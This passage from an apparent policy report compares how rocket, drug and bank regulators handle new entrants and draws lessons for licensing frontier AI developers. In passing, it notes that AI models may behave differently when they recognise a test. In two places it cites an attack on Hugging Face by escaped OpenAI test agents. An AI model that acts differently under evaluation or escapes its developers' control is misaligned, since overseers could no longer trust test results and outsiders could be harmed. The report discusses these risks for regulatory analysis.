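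A tester could start with more confidence in the software, but then the confidence after testing would come mostly from that starting assumption. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. The tester must already believe the claim, more or less fully, before the test begins.

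Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the common ones show up first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

A company's good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that its next one will work. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even that figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no one has a convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

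Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers let engineers simulate far more testing, but that the remaining doubt then shifts to whether the tests are trustworthy. This is a serious worry with AI models, which may behave differently when they recognize a test. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

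Driverless cars raise the same problem. Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles when Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warned, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that confirming very low failure rates might take more failure-free driving than is feasible. Some researchers have responded by tying each expansion of a fleet to the evidence gathered so far.

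Statistics can help a regulator decide whether a developer's releases go wrong one time in five or one time in 50, but they can't show that a release has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, whether the developer is new or old. That requires evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that outside controls would stop it from doing serious harm. Without either, the regulator must keep the model off the market or openly accept a larger risk, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as a social and political decision.

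### Choosing a reference class for AI

Before choosing a class, an AI regulator must decide what counts as a failure. The FAA counts a flight as a failure if something went wrong that could have sent debris outside its planned path, on that flight or a later one, even if the satellite reached orbit. A satellite that reaches orbit and then doesn't work is a commercial failure, but it doesn't count against the rocket's public safety record. The 2025 draft also allows for partial failures, so a fuel leak that might have destroyed a booster can count as half a failure.

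A rocket flight can count as a failure once the rocket leaves the pad, even by accident. By analogy, an AI release that a developer cancels after a bad test would not count as a failure. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents would count, even though OpenAI had not released them.

The choice of class can then change the answer completely. There are no reliable incident counts, but the nine companies' grades in the Future of Life Institute's index can illustrate the problem. The percentages in the table come from counting an F as a failure and applying the FAA's method for a first launch. They are not accident risks, because an F partly reflects poor disclosure.

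| Reference class | Companies with an F | FAA-style starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Founded in 2021 or later | 3 of 4 | 95% |
| Released their first model in 2023 | 3 of 8 | 58% |
| Released their first model in 2023 and published a safety framework within a year | 0 of 1 | 80% |

A new company that publishes a framework promptly might prefer the last class, whose only member is Anthropic. That class has a perfect record, but the upper end of the interval under the FAA's method is still 80%, because one case is little evidence. Using the upper end therefore discourages applicants from choosing a very small class with a good record. It also gives a careful newcomer little credit for resembling Anthropic until more companies do.

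The difference in risk between new and experienced firms varies too much across industries for an AI regulator to get more cases by borrowing from other industries. In the FAA's 2005 figures, new rocket operators failed more than two and a half times as often as experienced developers. New American trucking firms had only slightly more crashes per mile than old ones. An AI regulator could borrow the FAA's procedure, but it would make no sense to copy the FAA's figure of 0.86.

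A workable class for AI would probably group developers by a few features that plausibly affect safety and that outsiders can check, such as whether the company has run safety tests on a frontier model before, whether its safety staff can stop a release, and whether it publishes its model weights. The regulator should choose these features before it sees an application, and test them against new incidents as they occur. The FAA's draft includes a simple check of this kind, which requires an operator to reconsider the estimation method if a rocket's two most recent failures are closer together than the estimate implies, allowing for chance. For a predicted failure rate of 5%, that means two failures within 13 flights.

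## How do drug regulators handle a company with no history?

The FAA assumes that a beginner's rocket will probably fail and limits how many people the failure could hurt. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, instead requires the same proof from every sponsor, new or established. A sponsor is the company or person responsible for a drug's trials and its application for approval.

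This burden of proof goes back to 1937, when more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had been in business for about 40 years, but it had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture for safety. A 1938 law made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and amendments in 1962 made them show that it also worked.

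### From first trial to pharmacy

The FDA doesn't license sponsors as organizations, so even a start-up with two employees can apply to test a drug on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a sponsor must go through the investigational new drug process before clinical research begins. It submits the results of animal tests, a description of how it makes the drug, a plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may start. At this step the FDA judges the product and the plan and checks the doctors' credentials, but the company doesn't have to account for its lack of a track record.

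The sponsor then tests the drug in people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people, many of them healthy. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. It typically involves 300 to 3,000 people, according to *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from the professional society RAPS. The FDA is still judging the product, though it also sees how promptly the sponsor reports serious side effects.

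Even phase 3 trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 0.1%, or 1,000 cases among a million users.

If the results are good, the sponsor applies for approval. FDA staff usually examine the trial data within ten months, or six for drugs that promise a major advance. Drugs with a new active ingredient first go through a two-month check. The FDA then approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong, and the sponsor may fix the problems and resubmit. The decision applies only to that drug, not to the sponsor's next one.

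Inspectors look more closely at the company. They visit the factory to see whether staff keep it clean, test each batch and maintain honest records. They also visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and compare patients' files with the data in the application. *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (2008), covered 185 applications for new drugs and biological products, 181 of which involved a factory inspection. A sponsor without a factory can hire a contractor to make the drug, and inspectors then assess the contractor.

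Applicants find inspections the hardest step to follow. They told Eastern Research Group, for its *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016), that inspections were a "black box" because they couldn't tell who was in charge or how far the work had got. An inspection can take four months to plan and carry out, so inspectors may find a problem too late for the applicant to fix it before the FDA's deadline.

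Before approval, the FDA and the sponsor negotiate the label, which lists the drug's approved uses, doses and warnings. The label covers only the drug, not its sponsor. A sponsor that wants to add a use needs new trial evidence, although doctors may already prescribe the drug for other purposes.

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA monitors both the drug and the company. The sponsor must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw its approval. Many drugs reach the market with unanswered questions. Of the 130 approved products in Booz Allen's sample, 111 came with commitments to do further studies, 733 in all. Since 2008 the FDA has been able to require such studies. A sponsor builds a track record by keeping these commitments.

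A first-time sponsor has some history well before approval. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, put the time from a drug's discovery to its approval at 12 to 15 years. During the years of trials, the FDA sees the company's plans, its reports of side effects and its answers to difficult questions. A new AI developer can make its first release before any regulator has observed it in this way.

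### Does inexperience matter?

Drug sponsors with no earlier FDA approval are less likely to win approval in the first round of review. A Booz Allen study commissioned by the FDA found that they did so 38% of the time, compared with 55% for sponsors with an earlier approval. The study covered 55 applications from inexperienced sponsors and 130 from experienced ones, submitted from fiscal year 2002 to 2007. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25. Booz Allen did not assess the scientific quality of the applications, so the newcomers may have had worse drugs, worse paperwork or both.

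Company size explains part of the gap. Under the standard ten-month review, large companies won first-round approval 38% of the time and small ones 35%. Under the six-month priority review, the figures were 78% and 48%. Booz Allen suspects that small companies have more deficiencies to fix and too few people to fix them quickly. An earlier evaluation, which the FDA published in 2006, also found that small biotechnology companies with no approvals lacked staff who knew the American rules. If Booz Allen's explanation is right, an AI regulator that sets very short deadlines would hurt newcomers most, even if every developer gets the same deadline.

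The FDA often approves drugs that it rejected in the first round. Among applications submitted between 2008 and 2012, it had ruled on 64 resubmissions by mid-2016 and approved 48 of them, according to Eastern Research Group.

Danzon and colleagues studied an earlier part of the process, whether drugs got through each phase of trials. They used data on 1,910 compounds from more than 900 companies between 1988 and 2000, and counted a drug separately for each disease it was meant to treat. They estimated how the chance of success varied with the number of drugs the company had already worked on in the same phase, holding constant other factors such as the type of drug.

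| | People usually exposed | Success with one earlier drug | Success with long experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 94% | 90% (15 earlier drugs) |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 69% | 81% (25 earlier drugs) |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 51% | 81% (30 earlier drugs) |

Experience made little difference in phase 1, where trials are small and simple. The slight drop in success among experienced companies may mean that they abandon doubtful drugs sooner. Experience made a large difference in phase 3. Working on similar diseases brought no extra benefit, so companies probably learned how to run a big trial and deal with the regulator.

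However, when Danzon and colleagues allowed for lasting differences among the 22 largest companies, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant. Some large companies may be better at trials regardless of how many they have run. Yang and Aldrich faced the same difficulty with new businesses, where learning is hard to distinguish from the survival of the strongest.

Neither study measured harm to patients after approval. A newcomer's failed trial or rejected application mostly costs its investors money, because the FDA finds the problem before the drug goes on sale. The evidence therefore supports giving newcomers more help with complicated tests, but it doesn't show that the drugs they sell are more dangerous.

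### Why a fair regulator may still favour familiar companies

Large, established companies tend to get their drugs approved faster. The economist George Stigler would have seen this as a sign of regulatory capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that a regulator that favours no company could produce the same pattern.

In the model, the regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. It can't undo the damage to that reputation from approving a dangerous drug, because the public will remember the mistake even after a recall. Waiting brings more evidence, but patients who need the drug press for a decision. The regulator keeps updating its estimate of the drug's danger and approves the drug once the estimate falls below a limit. The limit is strict while the regulator is very uncertain, because more evidence might change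 its mind, and it relaxes as the uncertainty shrinks.

Each drug's danger has one part that is specific to the drug and another that reflects how careful the company is. The regulator learns about the second part from the company's earlier drugs, so it starts out less uncertain about a familiar company. After a review of length t, its remaining uncertainty is

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

where v is the uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and σ² is how noisy the evidence is. Suppose that drugs and companies each contribute a variance of 1, and that σ² is 1 when t is in years. For a newcomer, v is 2. For a company with nine approved drugs, Carpenter's formula reduces the company's part to 0.1, so v is 1.1. The newcomer's drug then needs about five more months of evidence to reach the same level of certainty. These inputs are invented, but they show how a delay can arise when both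 companies face the same rule.

A familiar company with a slightly worse safety reputation than average can still get approved faster than an unknown one. The regulator knows roughly how bad the familiar company is, while the unknown one could be much worse. This advantage disappears if the reputation is bad enough or the review goes on long enough.

Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson and a 1995 GAO report that both found shorter reviews for companies that had submitted more applications. These findings fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that experienced companies write better applications. Carpenter proposes a test to help separate learning from capture. If learning is the cause, the advantage of large companies should shrink or vanish once researchers account for the number of earlier submissions.

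An AI regulator could easily develop the same habit with OpenAI or Anthropic without any corruption. The delay would also hurt a start-up more, since it may have no other product to bring in revenue while it waits. A good remedy would be to start learning about newcomers earlier, before they have a model ready for release, while holding them to the same safety standard.

The regulator may also be unfamiliar with the type of product. Carpenter's model predicts that the first drug for a disease will be approved faster than later ones, because patients with no treatment press hardest. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found the opposite for medical devices. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. The data covered 847 approvals of high-risk devices in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's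 the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), a trade blog's account of an earlier draft. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern's pioneers were new to a category, but many could have been old companies. The cause of their delays still matters for new companies. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell by about 40% for later devices once the FDA had published guidelines on what an application should contain, according to Stern's conference summary. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about the procedure, which a regulator can reduce by publishing its requirements.

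FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's point that drugs are fairly uniform products with decades of regulation behind them, while devices vary more. Frontier AI is probably closer to devices, since regulators have little experience with it and its capabilities keep changing. Established developers could talk to officials to work out what an unwritten rule means, but a newcomer would have to guess.

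### Help for newcomers

A sponsor can ask to meet the FDA before its first human trial, at the end of phase 2 and shortly before it applies for approval. Under an agreement with the industry that runs to September 2027, the FDA aims to hold the first and last of these meetings within 60 days of a request and the end-of-phase-2 meeting within 70. For unusual products, a sponsor can ask for an informal discussion even earlier, while it is still planning animal tests.

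Companies without an earlier approval seem to need these meetings most, but they have often skipped them. In Booz Allen's sample, about half of these sponsors held no end-of-phase-2 meeting, compared with 28% of experienced sponsors. Booz Allen saw this as a missed chance to find problems early.

The report's own counts give little support for that view, though. Among inexperienced sponsors, 16 of the 44 that held the last meeting before applying won first-round approval (36%), compared with five of the 11 that skipped it (45%). Among experienced sponsors, the rates were 54% for those that held the meeting and 61% for those that skipped it. These groups are small, and sponsors with difficult drugs may be more likely to ask for advice, so the meetings could still have helped.

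Better evidence supports regular contact during the review. In October 2012 the FDA began holding extra meetings with sponsors of new drugs partway through the review and near its end. Eastern Research Group found that first-round approvals rose from 54.8% of 219 earlier applications to 79.5% of 171 later ones. The rise remained statistically significant after the evaluators accounted for priority status. The new system also gave reviewers two more months. It covered experienced sponsors too, so it's unclear whether the gap between them and newcomers narrowed.

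The application fee is another obstacle for a new company. In the year to September 2026, it was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. The FDA waives the fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market, but the company must still meet the same standard of evidence. An AI regulator would need to define a small company differently, because a developer like Safe Superintelligence could have few employees and billions of dollars.

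Newcomers can also hire contract research organizations, which run trials for other companies. A sponsor may transfer legal duties to the contractor in writing but keeps any it doesn't transfer. The contractor supplies experienced staff and tested routines, but the sponsor still has to recognize poor work, which ValuJet failed to do with its maintenance contractor.

A partnership with another drug company gives a new company more help, because the partner helps develop the drug. Danzon and colleagues found that drugs developed in partnerships were 9 percentage points more likely to get through phase 2 and 14 points more likely to get through phase 3. Partners may have picked the more promising drugs, which would explain some of the difference. In AI, a start-up that borrowed a leading lab's safety team would have to show its unreleased model to a competitor, so independent testing companies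 are probably a more practical source of help.

Even with this help, proof is expensive, especially for small companies. Carpenter cites Lacy Glenn Thomas's finding that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more among small drug companies than among large ones. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) found that after the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device, more companies entered the market and innovation increased, most of all among smaller companies with less regulatory experience.

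### What carries over to AI

AI regulators could copy the rule that a company needs no track record to begin but must produce evidence before it exposes more people to its product. They could also copy the trial-site inspections, in which FDA inspectors compare patients' files with the reported data. An AI inspector could compare the raw logs of a developer's safety tests with the summary it submitted. This would be especially useful with a newcomer, whose honesty nobody has had a chance to judge.

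Drug trials work well partly because most of a drug's effects are on the person who takes it. A trial with 3,000 patients gives 3,000 results, and a comparison group shows which illnesses the drug caused. Developers could run similar trials to learn whether a chatbot gives harmful medical advice or makes lonely users lonelier. But if 3,000 people use a model for a month and nobody tries to build a weapon with it, the regulator has learned almost nothing about what a determined attacker could do. To learn that, the regulator needs experts who try to misuse the model.

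A doctor can also stop a trial when patients fall ill. Some injuries are permanent, but the drug doesn't copy itself or spread to people outside the trial. A developer can withdraw a model this way only if it has kept the weights private. AI tests can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI regulator may therefore need to check a newcomer's security before the first serious tests, earlier than the FDA inspects a factory.

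The most troublesome difference is that an AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than a successful drug trial of the same size. A drug acts the same way in a trial as in a pharmacy customer's body. Patients and doctors may behave differently because they know they are being watched, but researchers deal with this by hiding who received the drug and who received a placebo.

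The FDA can approve a drug from an unfamiliar company because the trials reveal so much about the drug. Tests of AI models reveal less, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on information about the company, including its staff, finances and ability to respond when something goes wrong.

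## How do bank regulators admit a new bank?

Bank regulators license a new bank as an organization because they could not approve every loan in advance. A bank's main product is a promise to return depositors' money when they ask for it, and whether it can keep that promise depends on loans it has not made yet. A drug, by contrast, has the same formula in every batch, so a regulator can judge it from trials.

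In the United States, most depositors have little reason to do this checking themselves, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, normally repays up to $250,000 per depositor if a bank fails. The insurance also stops savers from rushing to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. The FDIC's fund bears the loss, so the FDIC decides which new banks to insure.

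A frontier developer is more like a bank than a drug because it keeps changing its models and safeguards after release, and its customers can't easily judge the risks.

### What founders have to show

An American bank needs a charter, which is its licence to operate, and deposit insurance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, grants national charters, and the states grant their own. Founders use one form to apply for both the charter and the insurance. According to the FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016), they must describe the planned business, the managers and directors, the starting capital, the computer systems and the community the bank will serve. (A de novo bank is a new one that has to build its customer base from scratch.)

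By law the FDIC then weighs seven factors: the bank's financial history and condition, its capital, its earnings prospects, the character and fitness of its management, the risk to the insurance fund, the needs of the community, and whether the bank's legal powers fit the law. A new bank has no financial history, so the decision depends mostly on the other factors.

The business plan must cover the bank's first three years and show that it would have enough capital throughout. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson explain in *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status* that the founders also need experienced senior managers and at least two outside directors who have worked in banking. They warn that experience at an established bank may not prepare someone to run a new one. An FDIC examiner meets the founders and proposed directors to find out whether they understand their duties and could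 carry out the plan.

Capital is the owners' money, and it absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and other assets, paid for with $90 million of deposits and $10 million of capital. It can lose $10 million before its depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that Georgia requires $3 million to start a bank and New Jersey $6 million, while New York may ask for more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. Regulators set a capital target of $32.5 million for BankMiami, which opened in March 2025. According to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* (2026), its chief executive told Congress that the founders raised most of the money fairly quickly and then waited six months before they could finish.

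Refusals are rare. In the year to April 2026 the FDIC approved 14 applications for deposit insurance and denied none, while two applicants withdrew. But weak applicants can find out early that they are likely to fail, because the FDIC meets founders before they apply and will comment on a draft. The OCC does sometimes refuse, and a record abroad is evidently not always enough to prevent it. It turned down Bunq, a European digital bank, over the financial resources, business plan and managerial competence of its proposed American bank, as Law360 reports in *OCC Denies EU Fintech's Charter Bid Over 'Significant' Gaps*.

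### Approval in two phases

Investors and senior staff are reluctant to commit to a bank that may never open, but the regulator wants to see the money and the staff before it approves the bank. In August 2026 the FDIC split its decision into two stages (*Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications*, 2026). Applicants who meet the requirements now receive a contingent authorization within 120 days and final approval within the following 12 months. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the steps.

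| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 business days after the application arrives | The FDIC confirms receipt |
| 30 days | Staff review the application, ask for anything missing and start background checks on directors and senior executives |
| 90 days | Staff interview the founders and managers |
| 120 days | The FDIC issues a contingent authorization, with a list of conditions to meet before opening |
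| Up to 12 months later | The founders complete their hiring, fundraising, supplier contracts and risk policies, and the FDIC makes its final decision |
| About 30 days before opening | Examiners inspect the bank, and the FDIC issues the insurance certificate if it passes |

The bank must open within 18 months of its contingent authorization. That authorization is not a promise of approval, but founders can show it to investors and recruits. Davis Polk notes that the FDIC has not said what will happen to an applicant who falls short at 120 days. The deadline also looks ambitious, since the median application in the year to April 2026 took 195 days from arrival, though only 110 from the day it was substantially complete.

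For the first three years after it opens, which regulators call the de novo period, a bank must hold extra capital and have its accounts audited. Examiners make a limited visit within six months, carry out a full examination within a year and then return every year, whereas they usually examine a healthy established community bank every 18 months. The FDIC often adds conditions for a particular bank, most commonly that it must get permission before changing its business plan or appointing new directors and officers.

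Erebor, a digital bank in Ohio for customers in cryptocurrency, AI and defence, went through the older process. The Paypers reported that the OCC conditionally approved it in October 2025 but could modify, suspend or rescind that approval until the bank met every condition for opening. The FDIC's order required at least $276 million in starting capital. Erebor must also keep its leverage ratio (roughly its capital divided by its average assets) at 12% or more for three years, and it had to prepare systems for handling its deposit accounts if it fails.

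Erebor opened in early 2026, and by the end of June it had $4.7 billion in assets, $4.1 billion in deposits and a leverage ratio of 38.81%, according to EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026). That very high ratio overstates how safe the bank was at the end of June, because it divides capital by average assets over the quarter, and most of Erebor's assets must have arrived late in the quarter. Assets minus deposits come to about $0.6 billion, so capital could not have been much more than 13% of assets on the last day. A regulator who relied on the published ratio would have missed how quickly the bank's capital was falling relative to its assets.

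### The British alternative

Britain lets a new bank open before it is fully set up. Since 2013 its regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, have offered an optional stage called mobilisation. The bank receives its licence with restrictions, which usually include a £50,000 limit on total deposits. It then has about 12 months to raise the rest of its capital, hire staff and complete its computer systems. The regulators lift the restrictions once they are satisfied.

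An American bank in the FDIC's second phase does much the same work, but it can't take deposits until it is ready. A British bank in mobilisation can test its systems with a few real accounts, with very little money at risk if something breaks. But £50,000 in deposits is too little to show how the bank will lend, so mobilisation mainly tests its operations.

The restrictions apply to well-known companies too. Revolut, a financial app with about nine million British customers, received a restricted banking licence in July 2024. Its existing business continued to serve those customers, but the new bank had to observe the £50,000 limit and was still in mobilisation more than a year later. An AI regulator could likewise let a large technology company keep its existing products while restricting its first frontier model.

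### When new banks fail

The best recent evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Lee and Yom (2016), in *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks*, followed 1,042 community banks that opened in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Of these, 133 (12.8%) failed, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. The new banks that failed had typically lent heavily for construction and land development, which collapsed with the housing market.

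New banks accounted for 27% of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3% of the cost to the insurance fund, or an estimated $8.9 billion. The failure of a single large mortgage lender, IndyMac, cost the fund more than $12 billion. On average, a new bank's failure cost less than half as much as an older bank's, mainly because new banks were small, with average assets of $216 million. The fund still lost about 31 cents for every dollar of those assets, so the losses were not small relative to the banks' size.

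*The Determinants of De Novo Bank Survival*, by Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago economist Robert DeYoung with Hasan and Hunter, compared 656 banks that opened in 1984 and 1985 with 1,288 small established banks in the same places. The new banks were less likely to fail at first, equally likely after about five years, and twice as likely after about seven. By the end of 1998, 23% of the new banks had failed, compared with 7% of the established ones.

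New banks follow the same adolescent pattern as Munich's firms, and their accounts show why. A new bank starts with a lot of capital and almost no bad loans, because borrowers who have just passed a credit check rarely stop paying straight away. But it loses money for about 18 months, which uses up capital, and it grows by about 20% a year, which spreads the remaining capital over more loans. DeYoung, in *Birth, growth, and life or death of newly chartered banks*, found that the typical new bank's capital ratio falls to the level of established banks after three years, while its profits take about ten years to catch up. In the years between, its earnings are still unsteady, but it no longer has extra capital to absorb losses.

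DeYoung combines these quantities in a Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital/assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

Return on assets is a year's profit divided by the bank's assets. Z measures how many standard deviations that return would have to fall below its average to wipe out the bank's capital, so a lower score means a greater risk of insolvency.

| Age of bank | Median return on assets | Capital/assets | Standard deviation of return | Z |
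|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 0.06% | 12.3% | 2.06% | 6.0 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.50% | 8.1% | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| 6 to 10 years | 0.74% | 7.6% | 1.95% | 4.3 |
| 11 to 14 years | 0.89% | 8.0% | 1.55% | 5.7 |
| Over 14 years | 0.97% | 8.7% | 1.29% | 7.5 |

The score is crude because it ranks even the youngest banks below established ones, although hardly any new banks failed in their first years. But it shows the drop in safety after the third year.

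The exact timing is less certain. DeYoung (2000), *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?*, studied a larger sample of 1,664 banks that opened between 1980 and 1985. Their failure rate matched that of established banks after about four years and was double that rate after about eight. The results differed greatly by opening year. Banks that opened in 1984 and 1985 reached their vulnerable years during the banking crisis of the late 1980s, and many failed. Those that opened in 1980 and 1981 failed at about the same rate as established banks. A bank's age seems to determine when it is fragile, but fragile banks usually fail only when the economy is bad.

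The two studies also have different findings on capital. In the smaller sample, low capital made failing banks fail sooner but did not predict which banks would fail. In the larger sample, banks that began with less capital were more likely to fail eventually. Extra capital gives a regulator more time to step in, but it may not make a badly run bank sound.

### How long should probation last?

These findings suggest that a three-year probation covers a new bank's safest years and ends as its risk of failure starts to rise. In August 2009, during the financial crisis, the FDIC announced that young banks were failing in disproportionate numbers, mostly between their fourth and seventh years, and extended the de novo period from three years to seven. Throughout that period, banks had to undergo yearly examinations and get approval before making any major change to their business plans.

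The FDIC (2009) also reported that the troubled new banks had commonly grown rapidly, relied on deposits that could be withdrawn quickly, departed from their approved plans and broken the conditions of their insurance. Like ValuJet, some had barely supervised the outside companies they worked with. Several of these faults appear only after a bank has been open for a while, so even a careful entry examination would have missed them.

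The longer period applied only to state-chartered banks supervised by the FDIC, though these made up about three-quarters of the new banks in Lee and Yom's sample. It lasted until April 2016, when the FDIC went back to three years. In *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing and De Novo Institution*, FDIC officials Eberley and Pearce (2016) recommended the change, arguing that new rules on capital and lending had made all banks safer and that supervision had improved. The number of banks on the FDIC's problem list had also fallen from 884 at the end of 2010 to 203 in September 2015.

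None of these reasons concerns the age at which new banks get into trouble. A healthier economy makes failures rarer at every age, but it doesn't move a bank's vulnerable years into its first three. The FDIC also had hardly any new evidence, because almost no banks had opened since 2010.

Jones and colleagues later defended the three-year period with a statistical model that used a bank's finances to estimate how likely it was to be new. After three years, most banks looked more like established ones, so they judged three years "likely appropriate". But their model treats high capital and few bad loans as signs of a new bank. It therefore classifies a bank as mature once it has used up its extra capital and begun to accumulate bad loans, which is when, by DeYoung's account, its most dangerous years begin. Justifying a three-year limit would require evidence from bank failures.

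Their results make a good case against any fixed probation period. Among banks between two and three years old, some already looked fully established while others still looked brand new. Jones and colleagues suggest that regulators consider performance as well as age. In the 1990s, the Federal Reserve, which supervises some state banks, examined a new bank every six months until it had earned two strong ratings in a row. An AI regulator could likewise keep a new developer on probation until it has passed several demanding inspections. But the bank evidence also suggests setting a minimum length, because a young company can look excellent before its first real test.

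### Why so few new banks open

From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened in the United States each year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. Many people blamed the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, including the seven-year probation for new banks. If they were right, similar entry rules for AI might keep out new developers.

Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation. They used data on each county's economy, population and new banks from 1976 to 2013 to predict how many banks would have opened under the old rules. Low interest rates were an important part of their explanation. A bank earns much of its income from the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors, and that gap shrinks when rates are near zero. New banks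 suffer most because they have no older loans at higher rates.

Existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas at about the same time, even though the seven-year probation didn't apply to them, so the probation can't be the whole explanation. Adams and Gramlich say the separate effect of regulation is hard to measure because the new rules arrived together with the weak economy, so the other 25% isn't necessarily due to regulation.

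That explanation implied that new banks would return when interest rates rose. At first this seemed to happen. Only six banks opened from 2011 to 2016, but 59 opened from 2017 to 2022. Rates had begun to rise in late 2015 and the FDIC had shortened its probation in 2016, so either change could have helped. The Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5% by 2023, but only six banks opened in 2024 and four in 2025.

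Another explanation is technology, which had the largest effect on bank formation between 1960 and 2023, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Large banks can now serve distant customers online, so a town without a local bank is a less attractive place to start one. The paper measures technology by national investment in computers and software, which has grown enormously since 1960. The estimated effect of technology may therefore include the effects of other things that grew over the same decades. The paper's measure of regulation is also weak, because it counts pages of federal rules for the whole economy, most of which have nothing to do with banks.

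They estimate that a large cut in both regulation and starting capital would add only a few new banks a year. They put the increase at 13 in one place and five or six in another, but even 13 would be a tenth of the old average. Strict entry rules probably kept some banks out, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them for most of the collapse. An AI regulator should be equally careful about blaming entry rules for a shortage of new developers, since the cost of computing or the strength of existing companies could keep them out regardless.

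### What capital can't absorb

Parts of the bank admission process would transfer to AI fairly easily. A regulator could give a new developer a provisional answer early, so that it can hire safety staff and raise money with some confidence. The regulator could also require approval for major changes of plan. A developer admitted with a customer-service chatbot would then need permission before publishing the model's weights or letting the model operate other companies' computers.

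Bank examiners also distrust a new bank's good first-year results. New loans look safe because borrowers haven't had time to default, and a new AI model may look safe because users haven't had time to find ways around its safeguards. Rapid growth makes both problems worse, because new loans or users make it harder to see how the older ones are turning out.

Capital requirements are much harder to copy for AI developers. A bank's capital absorbs losses and also gives examiners a measure of danger, because they can watch the capital ratio fall and step in before the money runs out. Nobody has a similar measure for an AI developer, since one with $7 billion and years of salaries covered could still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

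The $7 billion also would not undo the damage. A bank failure causes financial losses, and the insurance fund can repay most depositors in full. Money can also compensate the victims of some AI failures, such as a company whose files an agent deletes, and a regulator could reasonably ask for financial security against such failures when it licenses a developer. But no fund could compensate people for an epidemic, so an AI regulator has to rely on prevention for catastrophic risks.

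Regulators can also let some new banks fail because new banks are small. DeYoung argues against trying to prevent every failure, because losing a small bank does society fairly little harm and heavy capital requirements would discourage competitors. This argument is persuasive for a bank with $216 million in assets. It would also apply to an AI start-up with a few thousand users and a weak model, but not to a newcomer whose first model matches the best in the world.

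Banking offers a useful model for handling a company's closure. The FDIC usually arranges for a healthy bank to take over a failed one's deposits, often over a weekend, so customers can get their money on Monday. Before a new developer's first release, an AI regulator could ask it to name who would secure the weights and keep monitoring the model if the company ran out of money.

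## Which thresholds bring a new entrant under the rules, and which miss it?

A regulator can demand test results or a closure plan from a new developer only if the law covers that developer. Three American states and the European Union now have laws for frontier AI. Coverage under the American laws depends on how much computing a company used to train its model and how much revenue it had the previous year. A start-up can reach the computing threshold long before it reaches the revenue threshold.

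### Where the lines are

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

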